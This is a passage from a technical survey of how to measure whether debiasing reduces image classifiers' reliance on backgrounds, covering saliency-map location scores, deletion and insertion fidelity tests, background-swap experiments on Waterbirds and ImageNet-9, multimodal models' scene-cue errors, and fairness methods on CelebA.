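*Score-CAM* (2019) introduced this measure as the "energy-based pointing game", using a rectangular box around the object instead of a mask. Arras and colleagues call their version relevance mass accuracy. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) calls its version Importance Mass and uses absolute values, so evidence against the class counts too. Rao and colleagues count only positive relevance, so the two papers' percentages are not directly comparable.

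The chance level for the object share is the object's share of the image area, which is what a map that gives every pixel the same relevance would score. If the mallard fills 20% of the picture, an object share of 40% is twice chance, but if it fills 60%, the same 40% means the map favours the background. Boxes raise the chance level because they include some background, and relevance there counts as relevance on the bird. *Score-CAM* left out pictures in which the object filled more than half the image, because even a uniform map would score above 50% on them.

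The chance level also matters when the object stays the same size. Blurring a map usually moves its object share closer to chance, so debiasing can change the share just by making the maps sharper or more diffuse.

### Scores that compare shapes

Intersection over union, or IoU, first turns the map into a shape by keeping only the pixels above a threshold. It then divides the area that this shape $B$ has in common with the object mask $O$ by the area that the two cover together:

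$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap O|}{|B \cup O|}$$

Thresholding can raise the IoU even when the background's relevance hasn't changed. A common rule keeps pixels with at least 20% of the map's highest value. Suppose the mallard fills 20% of the image, and relevance is 1 on its bill, 0.5 on the rest of the bird and 0.3 on the forest. Every pixel passes, so the IoU is 20%. If debiasing raises the bill's relevance to 2 and changes nothing else, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.4, which excludes the forest and raises the IoU to 100%.

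According to *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), the best threshold depends heavily on the data and the architecture, and a fixed threshold may disadvantage some methods. Rao and colleagues chose their threshold on separate images, while Dembinsky and colleagues averaged the IoU over 101 thresholds.

Attention-IoU avoids thresholds. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, divide the map and the mask each by its own total, giving $\hat{m}$ and $\hat{o}$, and compute

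$$\text{mask score} = \frac{\sum_i \hat{m}_i \hat{o}_i}{\sum_i \left(\frac{\hat{m}_i + \hat{o}_i}{2}\right)^2}$$

The score is 1 if the map has exactly the shape of the mask and 0 if they don't overlap. Its chance level is unusually high. A uniform map scores $4a/(1+3a)$ when the object fills a fraction $a$ of the picture, so it scores 0.5 when the object fills 20%.

Serianni and colleagues tested the score on Waterbirds by training 20 networks at each strength of the link between bird and background. As the proportion of training birds on their matching background rose from 50% to 100%, the average mask score for the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42. The drop is in the expected direction, but a uniform map would also score 0.42 for a bird filling about 15% of the picture, so the score is hard to interpret without knowing the bird's area.

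The scores disagree most about maps that highlight only part of the object. For a bird that fills 20% of the picture, with a bill that makes up a tenth of the bird, they work out as follows:

| Map | Object share | IoU, threshold at 20% of maximum | Attention-IoU mask score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the picture | 20% | 20% | 0.50 |
| All relevance on the bill | 100% | 10% | 0.31 |
| Uniform over the bird | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

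A classifier that recognised ducks by their bills would be using only the object, yet its map ranks below one that highlights everything equally on both shape scores. Arras and colleagues criticise IoU because a classifier may need only part of the object. The object share is the better choice for asking whether a model uses the object or the background.

### A higher share with the same background

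Even the object share can rise without any change in the background's contribution. If debiasing raises the object's relevance from 20 to 60 while the background's stays at 30, the object share rises from 20/50 = 40% to 60/90 = 67%.

If these figures are accurate contributions to the logit, removing the background would lower the logit by 30 in both models. The debiased model may still make fewer mistakes, because a stronger signal from the bird can outweigh a misleading one from the forest. That would be an improvement, even though the model still uses the forest.

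Absolute amounts can mislead too:

| Model | Object relevance | Background relevance | Object share | Change in background relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 30 | 40% | – |
| Object signal grows | 60 | 30 | 67% | 0 |
| Background signal shrinks | 20 | 10 | 67% | −20 |
| All logits halve | 10 | 15 | 40% | −15 |

In the last row, the background has lost half its relevance, but only because the model halves all its logits, which doesn't change its answer for any picture. The object share correctly shows no shift there, but it doesn't distinguish the second row from the third.

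### Scores made for comparing two models

Sztukiewicz and colleagues defined four scores for comparing saliency maps before and after debiasing, all computed over a rectangle $R$ around the necktie. For birds, $R$ would be the background. Below, $p_i$ is the relevance of pixel $i$ in a single map, and $p_i^v$ and $p_i^d$ are its relevance in the baseline ("vanilla") and debiased models.

The Rectangle Relevance Fraction is the region's part of the total, calculated separately for each model:

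$$\text{RRF} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} p_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

This measure resembles the object share, but it adds positive and negative relevance together, which makes it unstable. LRP scores add up to the model's output, as Lapuschkin and colleagues state, so the denominator is close to zero whenever the output is. Suppose the bird contributes +20 and the forest −19. The total is 1, and the forest's fraction is −1,900%. If the forest contributes −21 instead, the total is −1 and the fraction is +2,100%. A few such pictures can dominate an average, and they are most likely where bird and background conflict. Using only positive relevance or absolute values keeps the fraction between 0 and 1.

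The Average Difference in Region is the average drop that Sztukiewicz and colleagues take as a sign of reduced reliance:

$$\text{ADR} = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{i \in R} (p_i^v - p_i^d)$$

This works if the region's relevance was positive before debiasing, but in the paper's maps, the necktie area had strongly negative relevance for smiling people who wore one. If debiasing removed that influence and took the relevance from −10 to 0, the ADR would be −10, which would make the debiasing look like a failure. Comparing absolute values would correct the sign, but the ADR would still be sensitive to the scale of the logits.

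The Decreased Intensity Fraction is the proportion of pixels in the region whose relevance fell by any amount. It measures how widespread the decrease is, but not how large. If 90% of the pixels lose 0.001 and the rest gain 1, the score is 90% even though total relevance has risen. Random fluctuations would give a score of about 50%, so that is the baseline for comparison.

The last score is a paired t-test. For each image, it takes the difference $d$ between the two models' average relevance in the region, and it tests whether the mean of these differences is above zero:

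$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d / \sqrt{n}}$$

Here $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ is the number of images. The result is 1 if $p < 0.01$ and 0 otherwise. With enough images, even a trivial difference gives a 1. An average drop of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives $t = 1$ for 100 images but $t = 3.2$ for 1,000, above the cutoff of about 2.3. The test also compares only these two trained models, so it can't show whether the drop would recur if someone trained them again.

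### Plausibility and fidelity

All these location scores measure plausibility, the agreement between a map and the region a person would expect the model to use. Fidelity is instead the agreement between a map and what changes the model's output. If a baseline model calls the mallard a landbird because of the trees, a map that highlights the trees has high fidelity but low plausibility.

*Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* uses probabilities to show that a saliency map can be accurate but look implausible. In photographs of ducks, water is more common than visible feet, so a patch of water can be stronger evidence for "duck" than a patch showing feet. A map that gave every patch its exact evidential value would then score water above feet, and no threshold could keep the whole duck while excluding the water.

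Location scores can measure fidelity if the background carries no information about the answer. Arras and colleagues met this condition by using questions about computer-generated objects on a plain grey surface, and Domeniconi and colleagues met it by using geometric shapes on backgrounds drawn from the same pool for every class. The Waterbirds training set, by contrast, was built so that the background helps predict the answer.

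In practice, location scores can also improve without a clear gain in fidelity. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained networks to recognise three types of brain tumour in 3,064 scans. One version also had to produce consistent Grad-CAM maps when the experimenters flipped or cropped a scan. Its pointing game score was 36.0%, compared with 27.2% for ordinary training, and the tumour's share of relevance was 18.0% instead of 11.2%. Of three fidelity scores, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. These changes were no larger than the variation between subsets of patients, so the experiment shows neither a clear gain nor a clear loss in fidelity.

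### Deletion and insertion tests

*RISE* (2018) proposed the usual fidelity tests, which change the picture and measure the effect on the model's output. The deletion test removes pixels from the most to the least relevant and plots the model's score for the class after each step. If the map is right, the score drops sharply early on, so a small area under the curve is good. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred picture and restores pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

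Deletion can distinguish a faithful map from one that is only plausible, as in the small model from the previous section. Before debiasing, the object contributes 2 to the logit and the background 3. Removing the background first gives logits of 5, 2 and 0, while removing the object first gives 5, 3 and 0. The map that ranks the background first correctly scores better, because the logit falls faster. After debiasing, the object contributes 2 and the background 0.6, so the map that ranks the object first scores better.

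Like occlusion, these tests have to replace the removed pixels with something, and the unfamiliar picture that results can lower the score by itself. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 and found that the methods' ranking in the deletion test depended strongly on the replacement. Rankings in the insertion test were steadier, but 80% of the insertion score came from highly unfamiliar pictures. None of the existing replacements they tried both removed the information and kept the picture familiar.

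They also proved that linear models have this problem. Input times gradient gives the best possible order if zeros replace the deleted values, but the plain gradient does if the experimenter adds random noise instead. In the small model before debiasing, input times gradient ranks the background higher, while the plain gradient ranks the object higher, so the choice between zeros and noise determines which map counts as faithful.

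Before-and-after comparisons are awkward when the test blanks out the background, because some debiasing methods train on such pictures, which makes them familiar to the debiased model but not to the baseline. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) adds that results depend on how many pixels the test removes at a time and on whether it tracks the predicted class or the correct one. These classes differ for exactly the pictures that the baseline gets wrong.

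Some fidelity scores have a more basic flaw, which is that fake maps can score well on them. Average Drop multiplies the picture by the map, so that only highlighted regions stay bright, and measures how much confidence the model loses. A map of all ones leaves the picture unchanged and gets a perfect score. Domeniconi and colleagues tried a less obvious fake, with a value of 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures and four networks, it scored about as well as real attribution methods on Average Drop and on ADCC, a composite score designed to catch such fakes.

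The fake did badly on ROAD, which compares removing the most relevant pixels first with removing the least relevant first. It fills the gaps by blending in the surroundings. A map with no information gains nothing from this comparison, since both orders are equally arbitrary. But ROAD uses only the order of the pixels, so it can't be used to check the relevance amounts used to calculate an object share.

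### What a sound report includes

A before-and-after report should give the absolute amounts of relevance on the object and on the background, along with the object share and its chance level. The amounts show whether the background lost influence or the object gained it, and the share doesn't change when only the scale of the logits does. The report should also include fidelity scores for both models, because their maps can't be compared if only one is accurate. Dembinsky and colleagues found cases in which the object share rose while fidelity fell.

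A study should use several attribution methods, preferably from different families, since gradient methods tend to agree with each other. It should also use several seeds, the random starting points for training, because two networks trained the same way can produce different maps. Dembinsky and colleagues used six attribution methods, with ten seeds for the baseline and five for each debiased setting. Akter and colleagues used one method and one seed, and list both as limitations.

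Results should be separate for images whose background agrees with the label and images whose background conflicts with it, because the background's effects can cancel out in an average. Suppose the background adds 30 to the correct class's logit for waterbirds on lakes and subtracts 30 for waterbirds in forests. In a test set with equal numbers of each, the background's average relevance is zero, the same as for a model that ignores the background.

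## Changing the background to measure reliance directly

In the before-and-after test, experimenters infer the model's reliance on the background from saliency maps. They can also measure this reliance directly by editing the background and leaving the object unchanged.

### Reliance on one image and on a dataset

Let $z(o, b)$ be the waterbird logit minus the landbird logit for a picture of object $o$ on background $b$, so that the model answers "waterbird" when $z$ is positive. Its reliance on the background in this picture is the change in $z$ when $b'$ replaces $b$:

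$$r = z(o, b') - z(o, b)$$

Suppose the baseline model gives the mallard in the forest a waterbird logit of 2 and a landbird logit of 3, so $z = 2 - 3 = -1$. On a lake, the logits are 3.5 and 1.5, so $z = 2$, and the reliance is $2 - (-1) = 3$. If a debiased model has $z = 1.2$ in the forest and $z = 1.8$ on the lake, its reliance is 0.6, a fifth of the baseline's, and it classifies the mallard correctly on both backgrounds.

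Halving all the logits would also halve $r$ without changing any answer, so $r$ should be compared with another effect, such as that of changing the bird. If replacing the mallard with a woodpecker changes $z$ by 4 in both models, the background had 75% as much effect as the bird before debiasing and 15% as much afterwards.

For a dataset, one can average the size of the change over $n$ pictures:

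$$R = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big| z(o_i, b_i') - z(o_i, b_i) \big|$$

Without the absolute values, birds moved from forest to lake would cancel out birds moved from lake to forest.

Any new background changes the output somewhat, even when one forest replaces another. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, therefore compared swaps between land and water with swaps within the same type. They tested two versions of CLIP and a related model, SigLIP, which classify a picture by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes. Each of the 5,794 test birds in Waterbirds appeared on four backgrounds, at the same position and size. A swap between land and water changed the difference between the two logits 1.67 times as much as a swap within a type in OpenAI's CLIP, 1.56 times in the other CLIP and 1.39 times in SigLIP. A swap within a type therefore had 60–72%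 of the effect of a swap between land and water. An experiment without this control would have attributed the whole effect to the change of type.

Many papers report accuracy instead of logits. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* gives these figures for OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds (2022):

| Bird | Accuracy on water | Accuracy on land | Loss on the mismatched background |
|---|---|---|---|
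| Waterbird | 88.3% | 70.1% | 18.2 points |
| Landbird | 90.5% | 99.1% | 8.6 points |

Accuracy falls by an average of 13.4 points if both kinds of bird are weighted equally, but by 10.7 points if every test image is weighted equally, because landbirds are more common. Accuracy is easier to interpret than a change in logits, but it misses any change too small to alter the model's prediction.

### The ImageNet-9 tests

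Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built the best-known set of background swaps. They grouped ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect, with 450 test pictures per class. Then they cut out the objects and made several versions of the test set. In two of these, they pasted each object onto a background from another picture of the same class (Mixed-Same) or from a picture of a random class (Mixed-Rand). In a third, they covered the object with a repeated strip of its own background, leaving only background.

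The difference in accuracy between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand is the background gap. These are the results for two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and one only on the nine classes:

| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |
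| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

Mixed-Same is a useful control because both mixed versions contain rough edges and other traces of editing. The ImageNet network's accuracy was 19.9 points lower on Mixed-Rand than on the original pictures, but it was already 13.9 points lower on Mixed-Same, where the background still suited the class. Ordinary accuracy is also a poor measure of reliance on the background. The two networks were almost equally accurate on the original pictures, yet one had more than twice the background gap of the other.

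Across all the networks tested, the gap was 6–14 points after training on ImageNet and 13–22 points after training on the nine classes. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues could find some background that made a classifier name the background's class instead. They also estimated that for about 35% of the pictures, a classifier needed the background to get the answer right. That figure may be too high. They used Mixed-Rand to represent the object by itself, so some failures they attributed to a missing background may come from the editing.

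More accurate networks did better on background-only pictures, but they also tended to have smaller gaps. A network can therefore get better at classifying pictures from the background alone while becoming less likely to be misled by the background. Dembinsky and colleagues similarly report accuracy on the object alone and on the shortcut alone separately.

Xiao and colleagues also ran an early before-and-after comparison by training a network on Mixed-Rand pictures, in which the background carries no information about the label. It scored 17.3 percentage points higher than the ordinary network on Mixed-Rand test pictures and only about 15% on backgrounds alone, where guessing gives 11%. It lost some accuracy on the original pictures. Its saliency maps for two pictures highlighted more of the object than the ordinary network's maps did. The maps agreed with the accuracy results, but the case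 for reduced reliance on the background would be just as strong without the maps.

### Noise on the object or on the background

A gentler edit adds random noise to one region and leaves the rest intact. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, did this with RIVAL10, a dataset of about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten classes, with an object mask for each. They measured accuracy with noise on the object only ($a_{fg}$) and with noise on the background only ($a_{bg}$), at seven noise levels. From these they calculated relative foreground sensitivity:

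$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2 \min(\bar{a},\, 1 - \bar{a})}, \qquad \bar{a} = \frac{a_{fg} + a_{bg}}{2}$$

The score ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive if noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background. The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average accuracy. If a network gets 60% with a noisy object and 80% with a noisy background, the average is 70%. The largest possible gap is 60 points, between 40% and 100%, so RFS is 20/60 = 0.33. For a network with 40% and 60%, the largest possible gap is 100 points, so the same 20-point gap gives an RFS of 0.20.

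Most networks were more sensitive to noise on the object than to noise on the background. Adversarial training teaches a network to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its input. Surprisingly, ResNets trained this way had the lowest RFS of all the groups, much lower than ordinary ResNets, so they were relatively more sensitive to the background.

Noise can hurt a network by adding misleading patterns as well as by hiding useful ones, so sensitivity to noise doesn't exactly measure reliance. But other tests support the same conclusion. When Moayeri and colleagues replaced backgrounds with plain grey, adversarially trained ResNets were among the networks that lost the most accuracy. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compares 89 models on unedited photographs with and without the usual cues. On photographs without the cues, adversarially trained ResNets did worst relative to the accuracy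 expected from their results with the cues.

Moayeri and colleagues then checked whether these differences would have shown up in saliency maps. They made Grad-CAM maps, kept the pixels above a threshold of 0.5, and calculated the IoU of those pixels with the object mask. The average IoU was similar across models, even though their RFS differed widely. Someone comparing an ordinary ResNet with an adversarially trained one by this score could easily have concluded that they used the background about equally.

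IoU and Grad-CAM both have weaknesses, so the object share or another attribution method might have detected the difference. The maps did differ between classes, with low agreement for ships and birds, two of the classes in which noise on the background did the most damage.

### Current image classifiers

Newer networks still depend on the background. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP, on 953,862 composite pictures. They ranked backgrounds by how far the background's original class was from the object's class, rather than sorting them into matching and mismatched. They calculated this distance from the final-layer weights of ten classifiers, in which similar classes have similar weights.

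In every model, accuracy fell steadily as the distance grew. It dropped by 9–19 points between the closest and the most distant backgrounds, and CLIP showed the same pattern even though it had learned from captions rather than class labels. With the object on a neutral background, accuracy was about 12–16 points lower than on the original pictures. With the object removed, six representative models still predicted the right class out of 1,000 for 13.3% of the pictures on average.

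The average drop over all 35 models was 14.5 points. After Bersch and colleagues adjusted for the object's size and position and for the difficulty of individual backgrounds and cut-outs, 9.9 points remained. Distances based on the meaning of the class names did not give the same steady decline. Some backgrounds, more often indoor or urban than natural, made objects easier to recognise when they were out of place.

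In some errors made by one vision transformer, many patches carried evidence for the correct object, but the token that produces the final answer still favoured another class. The correct class was among the top five in 98.7% of these cases. A heatmap of where the network had detected the object would look reassuring even though the answer was wrong.

CounterAnimal avoids composites by using natural photographs of animals in common and uncommon surroundings, but these photographs differ in more than their backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that every CLIP model tested scored more than 5 points lower in the uncommon surroundings. For two of them, the gap was still about 10 and 6 points when the experimenters isolated the animal from its background, so the background can't be the whole explanation. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of the loss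 to differences in viewpoint and scale and to confusion between similar species. These other differences make a controlled background swap worth the extra work.

### Multimodal language models

Multimodal language models answer questions about pictures in words. They can overlook an object when the background is unusual for it, or report an absent object because the background suggests it.

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, measured both without editing. For each type of object, GPT-4 proposed up to 32 things that often appear with it, such as a feeder with a bird. An object detector then ranked photographs by how clearly each cue was present, and the models said whether they saw the object. These are the results on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, for the 100 photographs with the strongest and the 100 with the weakest sign of the cue, averaged over object types:

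| Model | Finds the object, with cue | Without cue | Reports an absent object, with cue | Without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

Hosseini and colleagues kept the cue with the largest gap for each object, so these gaps describe the worst cue found. Choosing the largest of many noisy estimates also tends to exaggerate the gap, though the gaps exceeded those from a random baseline. The photographs may also differ in other ways, such as in how large the object is. Telling the models to ignore misleading background cues, or even naming the cue, did not remove the gap.

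Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, used edits with a control. They erased an object from a photograph, filled the gap with plausible background and left the things that usually accompany it. Then they asked the model whether the object was there. As a control, they asked about an absent object unrelated to the scene, using the same edited picture:

$$R = \Pr(\text{wrong about the erased object}) - \Pr(\text{wrong about the unrelated object})$$

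If a model wrongly reports the erased object 30% of the time and the unrelated one 5% of the time, its reliance on the scene is 25 percentage points. Subtracting the 5% removes errors caused by a general tendency to answer "yes".

Reliance measured on edited pictures also predicted behaviour on unedited ones. Across 18 open models, its rank correlation with false reports on ordinary COCO photographs was 0.78, and 0.77 after adjusting for each model's tendency to say "yes". This is some of the best evidence that edited pictures reveal something about normal use. The correlation was weaker, at 0.59 across 30 models, on web images collected to provoke false reports. On those images, the tendency to say "yes" predicted errors better, at 0.70.

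Other experiments show similar failures. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) describes a test in which a different object replaced the one in the question. Six models still identified the original object as present in 27–63% of cases. Within the Qwen3-VL family, the 32-billion-parameter model (35%) did no better than the 4-billion-parameter one (27%). In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), five models counted parts of altered versions of familiar things, and removing the background raised their average accuracy by 21 points.

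But removing the background doesn't always help. In *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), it improved recognition when the object was clear, but keeping the background helped when the object appeared as a silhouette without its details. Blurring the background gave the best results overall, presumably because it reduced distractions while preserving some of the scene.

Most of these figures come from small or open models, and none of the experiments covers the strongest commercial models of late 2026. The experiments do show that training on text as well as images has not removed reliance on the background.

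### An agent that proposes and tests a cue

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) automates the choice of what to change, using a language model that can generate pictures, edit them and run the classifier under study. The agent proposes a cue the classifier may rely on, such as educational settings for a teddy bear detector, and tests it with a few edits. It then generates new pictures of teddy bears with and without the cue and compares the scores. If the scores are too similar, the agent revises its proposal and starts again. It usually finishes after two to four rounds.

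To check the agent against known answers, Li and colleagues built 130 recognition systems to depend on attributes such as colour, background or the age of a person in the picture. The agent's descriptions predicted the systems' scores better than descriptions from agents that didn't check their own conclusions. The agent also reported that CLIP recognises teachers by classroom backgrounds and scientists by traditional laboratories, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to find pedestrians.

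The agent often missed a second cue when either cue was enough by itself. It found both in only 20% of these cases, compared with 80% when the system needed the two cues together. This is a serious problem for checking a debiased model, because the agent may stop after finding one shortcut and miss another that works just as well. The results also depend on the quality of the generated pictures. A picture generator prompted to show a teacher outside a classroom may also change the person's clothes or pose, so the comparison is less strict than pasting the same cut-out onto two backgrounds.

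### What editing cannot separate

Cut-out edges are the most obvious weakness of a background swap, but experimenters can control for them. Mixed-Same gives both sets of pictures the same kind of edges. Bersch and colleagues measured the jumps in brightness and colour at the object's outline in 30,000 composites. Accounting for these jumps hardly changed the relationship between distance and accuracy.

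It is harder to control for how well an object fits its new scene. Some backgrounds suit a given cut-out better than others in lighting, perspective and scale. A mallard looks odd in a forest if it is half the height of a tree, or if it is lit by low evening sun and the forest by noon sun. Bersch and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate these visual mismatches from the mismatch in meaning.

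Blanking out the object, even with a black rectangle, still reveals its size and proportions. Xiao and colleagues estimated this effect with a network trained on objects against black, which could not have learned from backgrounds. It still classified about 23% of the background-only pictures correctly, roughly twice the rate of guessing, so it would be wrong to count the whole 23% as reliance on the background.

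Filling the hole with realistic content can also leak information. Xiao and colleagues avoided using a neural network to fill it because the network might have learned to complete a damaged picture of a flower by adding an insect. Mohammad and Younis did use one, and found that placebo edits changed two models' answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did. Their control question uses the same edited picture, which accounts for general damage to the image. It would not account for a leftover shadow or reflection of the erased object, which could be a good reason to answer "yes".

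Some shortcuts can't be separated from the object. Cutting a seabird out of a photo keeps its plumage colour, its pose, the camera angle and the light on its feathers. If most of the waterbirds in a collection were photographed from boats, a classifier could learn to recognise that angle. It would then give the same answer on every background, so its measured reliance on the background would correctly be zero, but it would still fail on a waterbird photographed from a bridge.

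### Choosing where to intervene

Saliency maps can still suggest what to edit, as they did with the copyright tag on the horse pictures. Moayeri and colleagues used their maps to sort pictures by how much relevance fell on the background rather than the object. This turned up ships with high relevance on water and coasts, and birds with high relevance on twigs, branches and feeders. Editing these parts of the pictures can test whether the model relies on them.

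*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) adds noise to image features that predict a class but aren't part of the object. It locates these features with masks from a dataset built partly with saliency maps. For the loggerhead, a sea turtle, adding noise to one such background feature lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 96.9% to 23.1% and CLIP's from 84.6% to 30.8%. These drops show that both models were highly sensitive to that region. Adding the same amount of noise to an equally large patch elsewhere in the background would show how much of each drop was specific to that region.

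## What happens to the maps when debiasing does not use them

Many debiasing methods change the training images, the activations or a few weights without using saliency maps, which researchers compute only afterwards. Training does not reward the model for placing relevance on the object, so a shift of relevance towards the object is better evidence that the model uses it than the same shift in a model trained to produce such maps. But the maps sometimes stay the same when behaviour improves, and they can change a lot even when the network has learned no new features.

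### Neckties and smiles

For their experiment on neckties and smiling, Sztukiewicz and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and set the correlation at several strengths. Their baseline was a ResNet-50 that they fine-tuned for a single pass through the data, and they applied five debiasing methods to it. Their measure of unfairness was the equalized odds gap:

$$\text{gap} = \max\big(|\text{TPR}_1 - \text{TPR}_0|,\; |\text{FPR}_1 - \text{FPR}_0|\big)$$

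TPR is the fraction of smiling people the model labels as smiling, and FPR is the fraction of unsmiling people it labels as smiling. The subscripts 1 and 0 stand for people with and without a necktie.

The simplest method, threshold adjustment, changes only the cutoff above which the answer is "smiling". Suppose a necktie lowers the logit by 2. Smiling people get a logit of 1 without a necktie and −1 with one, while unsmiling people get −3 and −5. With a cutoff of 0, the model misses every smiling person with a necktie, so the gap is 100 points. With a cutoff of −2, it makes no mistakes and the gap is zero, although a necktie still lowers the logit by 2.

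Threshold adjustment changes only the cutoff applied to the logit. The maps explain the logit itself, so they must be identical before and after the adjustment, and in the experiment they were. Threshold adjustment also lowered accuracy as the correlation between neckties and smiling grew.

Adversarial fine-tuning trains a second network to detect the necktie, or the unfairness it causes, from the classifier's outputs or activations. The classifier is trained at the same time to do its task while making that detection difficult. Sztukiewicz and colleagues used two versions, ZhangAL and SavaniAFT.

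The last two methods belong to a family called ClArC, which removes a concept from the network's internal activations. It first finds a direction in the activations that separates pictures with neckties from pictures without them. A-ClArC adds this direction to the activations during fine-tuning, so that the necktie signal is present whatever the label and no longer helps to predict it. RR-ClArC instead penalises the logit's sensitivity to that direction. If $a$ stands for the activations and $v$ for the direction, the penalty is proportional to

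$$\Big(v^\top \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a}\Big)^2$$

ZhangAL optimises the equalized odds gap directly and narrowed it the most. It also moved relevance out of the necktie region on nearly all the scores. Both ClArC methods reduced the relevance there too, but they lowered accuracy. In the averaged maps, RR-ClArC removed almost all the relevance in the necktie region for three of the four combinations of necktie and smile. The results were similar with hats instead of neckties, and with Integrated Gradients instead of LRP.

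### Is the link two-way?

Sztukiewicz and colleagues conclude that fairness and moving relevance away from the protected attribute have a "bidirectional relationship", but the evidence is limited in both directions.

Threshold adjustment can make error rates more equal without changing the maps. The claim that making a model fairer shifts relevance in its maps can therefore hold only for methods that change the network. The two adversarial methods are consistent with this claim, but the size of their effect is unclear. The paper calls their reductions "modest" when describing the averaged maps and "significant" in its conclusion.

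No method changed only the relevance. The ClArC methods weakened the necktie's influence inside the network, which could have changed both the maps and the error rates. This supports using the maps as a measurement, but it doesn't show that moving relevance makes a model fairer. RR-ClArC is also a doubtful example of a method that does not act on the maps. The necktie's pixels affect the logit through the activations, so penalising the logit's sensitivity to the necktie direction tends to reduce the pixels' gradients as well.

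The methods also rank differently by gap than by shift in relevance. ZhangAL had the smallest gap, but Sztukiewicz and colleagues describe the shift as stronger for the ClArC methods. Five methods and one task give little basis for estimating how much fairness to expect from a given shift in the maps.

Threshold adjustment is a useful control for the calculation, since a difference between its maps and the baseline's would have revealed an error. It can't show how much further training alone changes the maps. Testing that would require fine-tuning the baseline on the same extra pictures without debiasing and comparing its maps too.

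### Where the relevance was to begin with

A claim that relevance moved from the background to the bird assumes that it was on the background before. Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Decompose-and-Compose*, checked this on two datasets, using a variant of Grad-CAM. One was Waterbirds. The other was Dominoes, in which each picture joins a photograph of a car or truck to a handwritten digit that usually predicts the label. They averaged the relevance per pixel over the training pictures:

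| Dataset | Region with more relevance per pixel | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Bird | 70.8% |
| Dominoes | Digit (the shortcut) | 72.8% |

Both models were trained in the ordinary way and misclassified more than a quarter of their worst group, yet their maps highlighted opposite regions. The pattern was stronger in pictures that the models classified with low loss. Noohdani and colleagues attribute this pattern to how easily each part of the picture predicts the label across the whole dataset.

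They also had some behavioural evidence that the maps highlighted the right regions. Their debiasing method cuts pictures apart along the maps and recombines the pieces, so they had to assume that the highlighted part was either the object or the shortcut. When they tried both assumptions, treating it as the object gave better worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds validation set, while treating it as the shortcut worked better on Dominoes.

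Average relevance per pixel can be higher on the bird even when most of the total relevance is on the background. If the bird fills 20% of the picture and its pixels average 0.6, against 0.3 for the background, the bird's total is 0.12 and the background's is 0.24, so the object share is 33%. Training pictures mostly show birds on matching backgrounds, so an average over them is weak evidence about waterbirds on land, where the model fails.

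Marani, Hanini and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in *ViG-Bias*, where they tested a classifier for blond hair on CelebA, a dataset in which hair colour is correlated with gender. In pictures that broke the correlation, the highlighted area overlapped more with the face than with the hair. This supports the usual view that the maps of biased models highlight the shortcut, although a coarse blob in the middle of the head would also overlap more with the face than with the hair around it.

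Researchers need to measure the baseline's maps on each group before they can claim that debiasing shifted relevance toward the bird. If the baseline already places most of the relevance on the bird, debiasing may raise worst-group accuracy by 20 points with little visible change in the maps. Relevance on the bird in the debiased model's map would prove very little, because the baseline's map might have looked much the same.

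### Retraining only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network in the ordinary way, then froze all the layers except the last and replaced that one with a new layer fitted on a small dataset in which all four groups were equally common. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy, weighted by the groups' shares of the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

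It works because the ordinary network has already learned to recognise the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this by testing networks on birds against plain grey:

| Training data | Worst-group accuracy, normal test pictures | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| In 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| In 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

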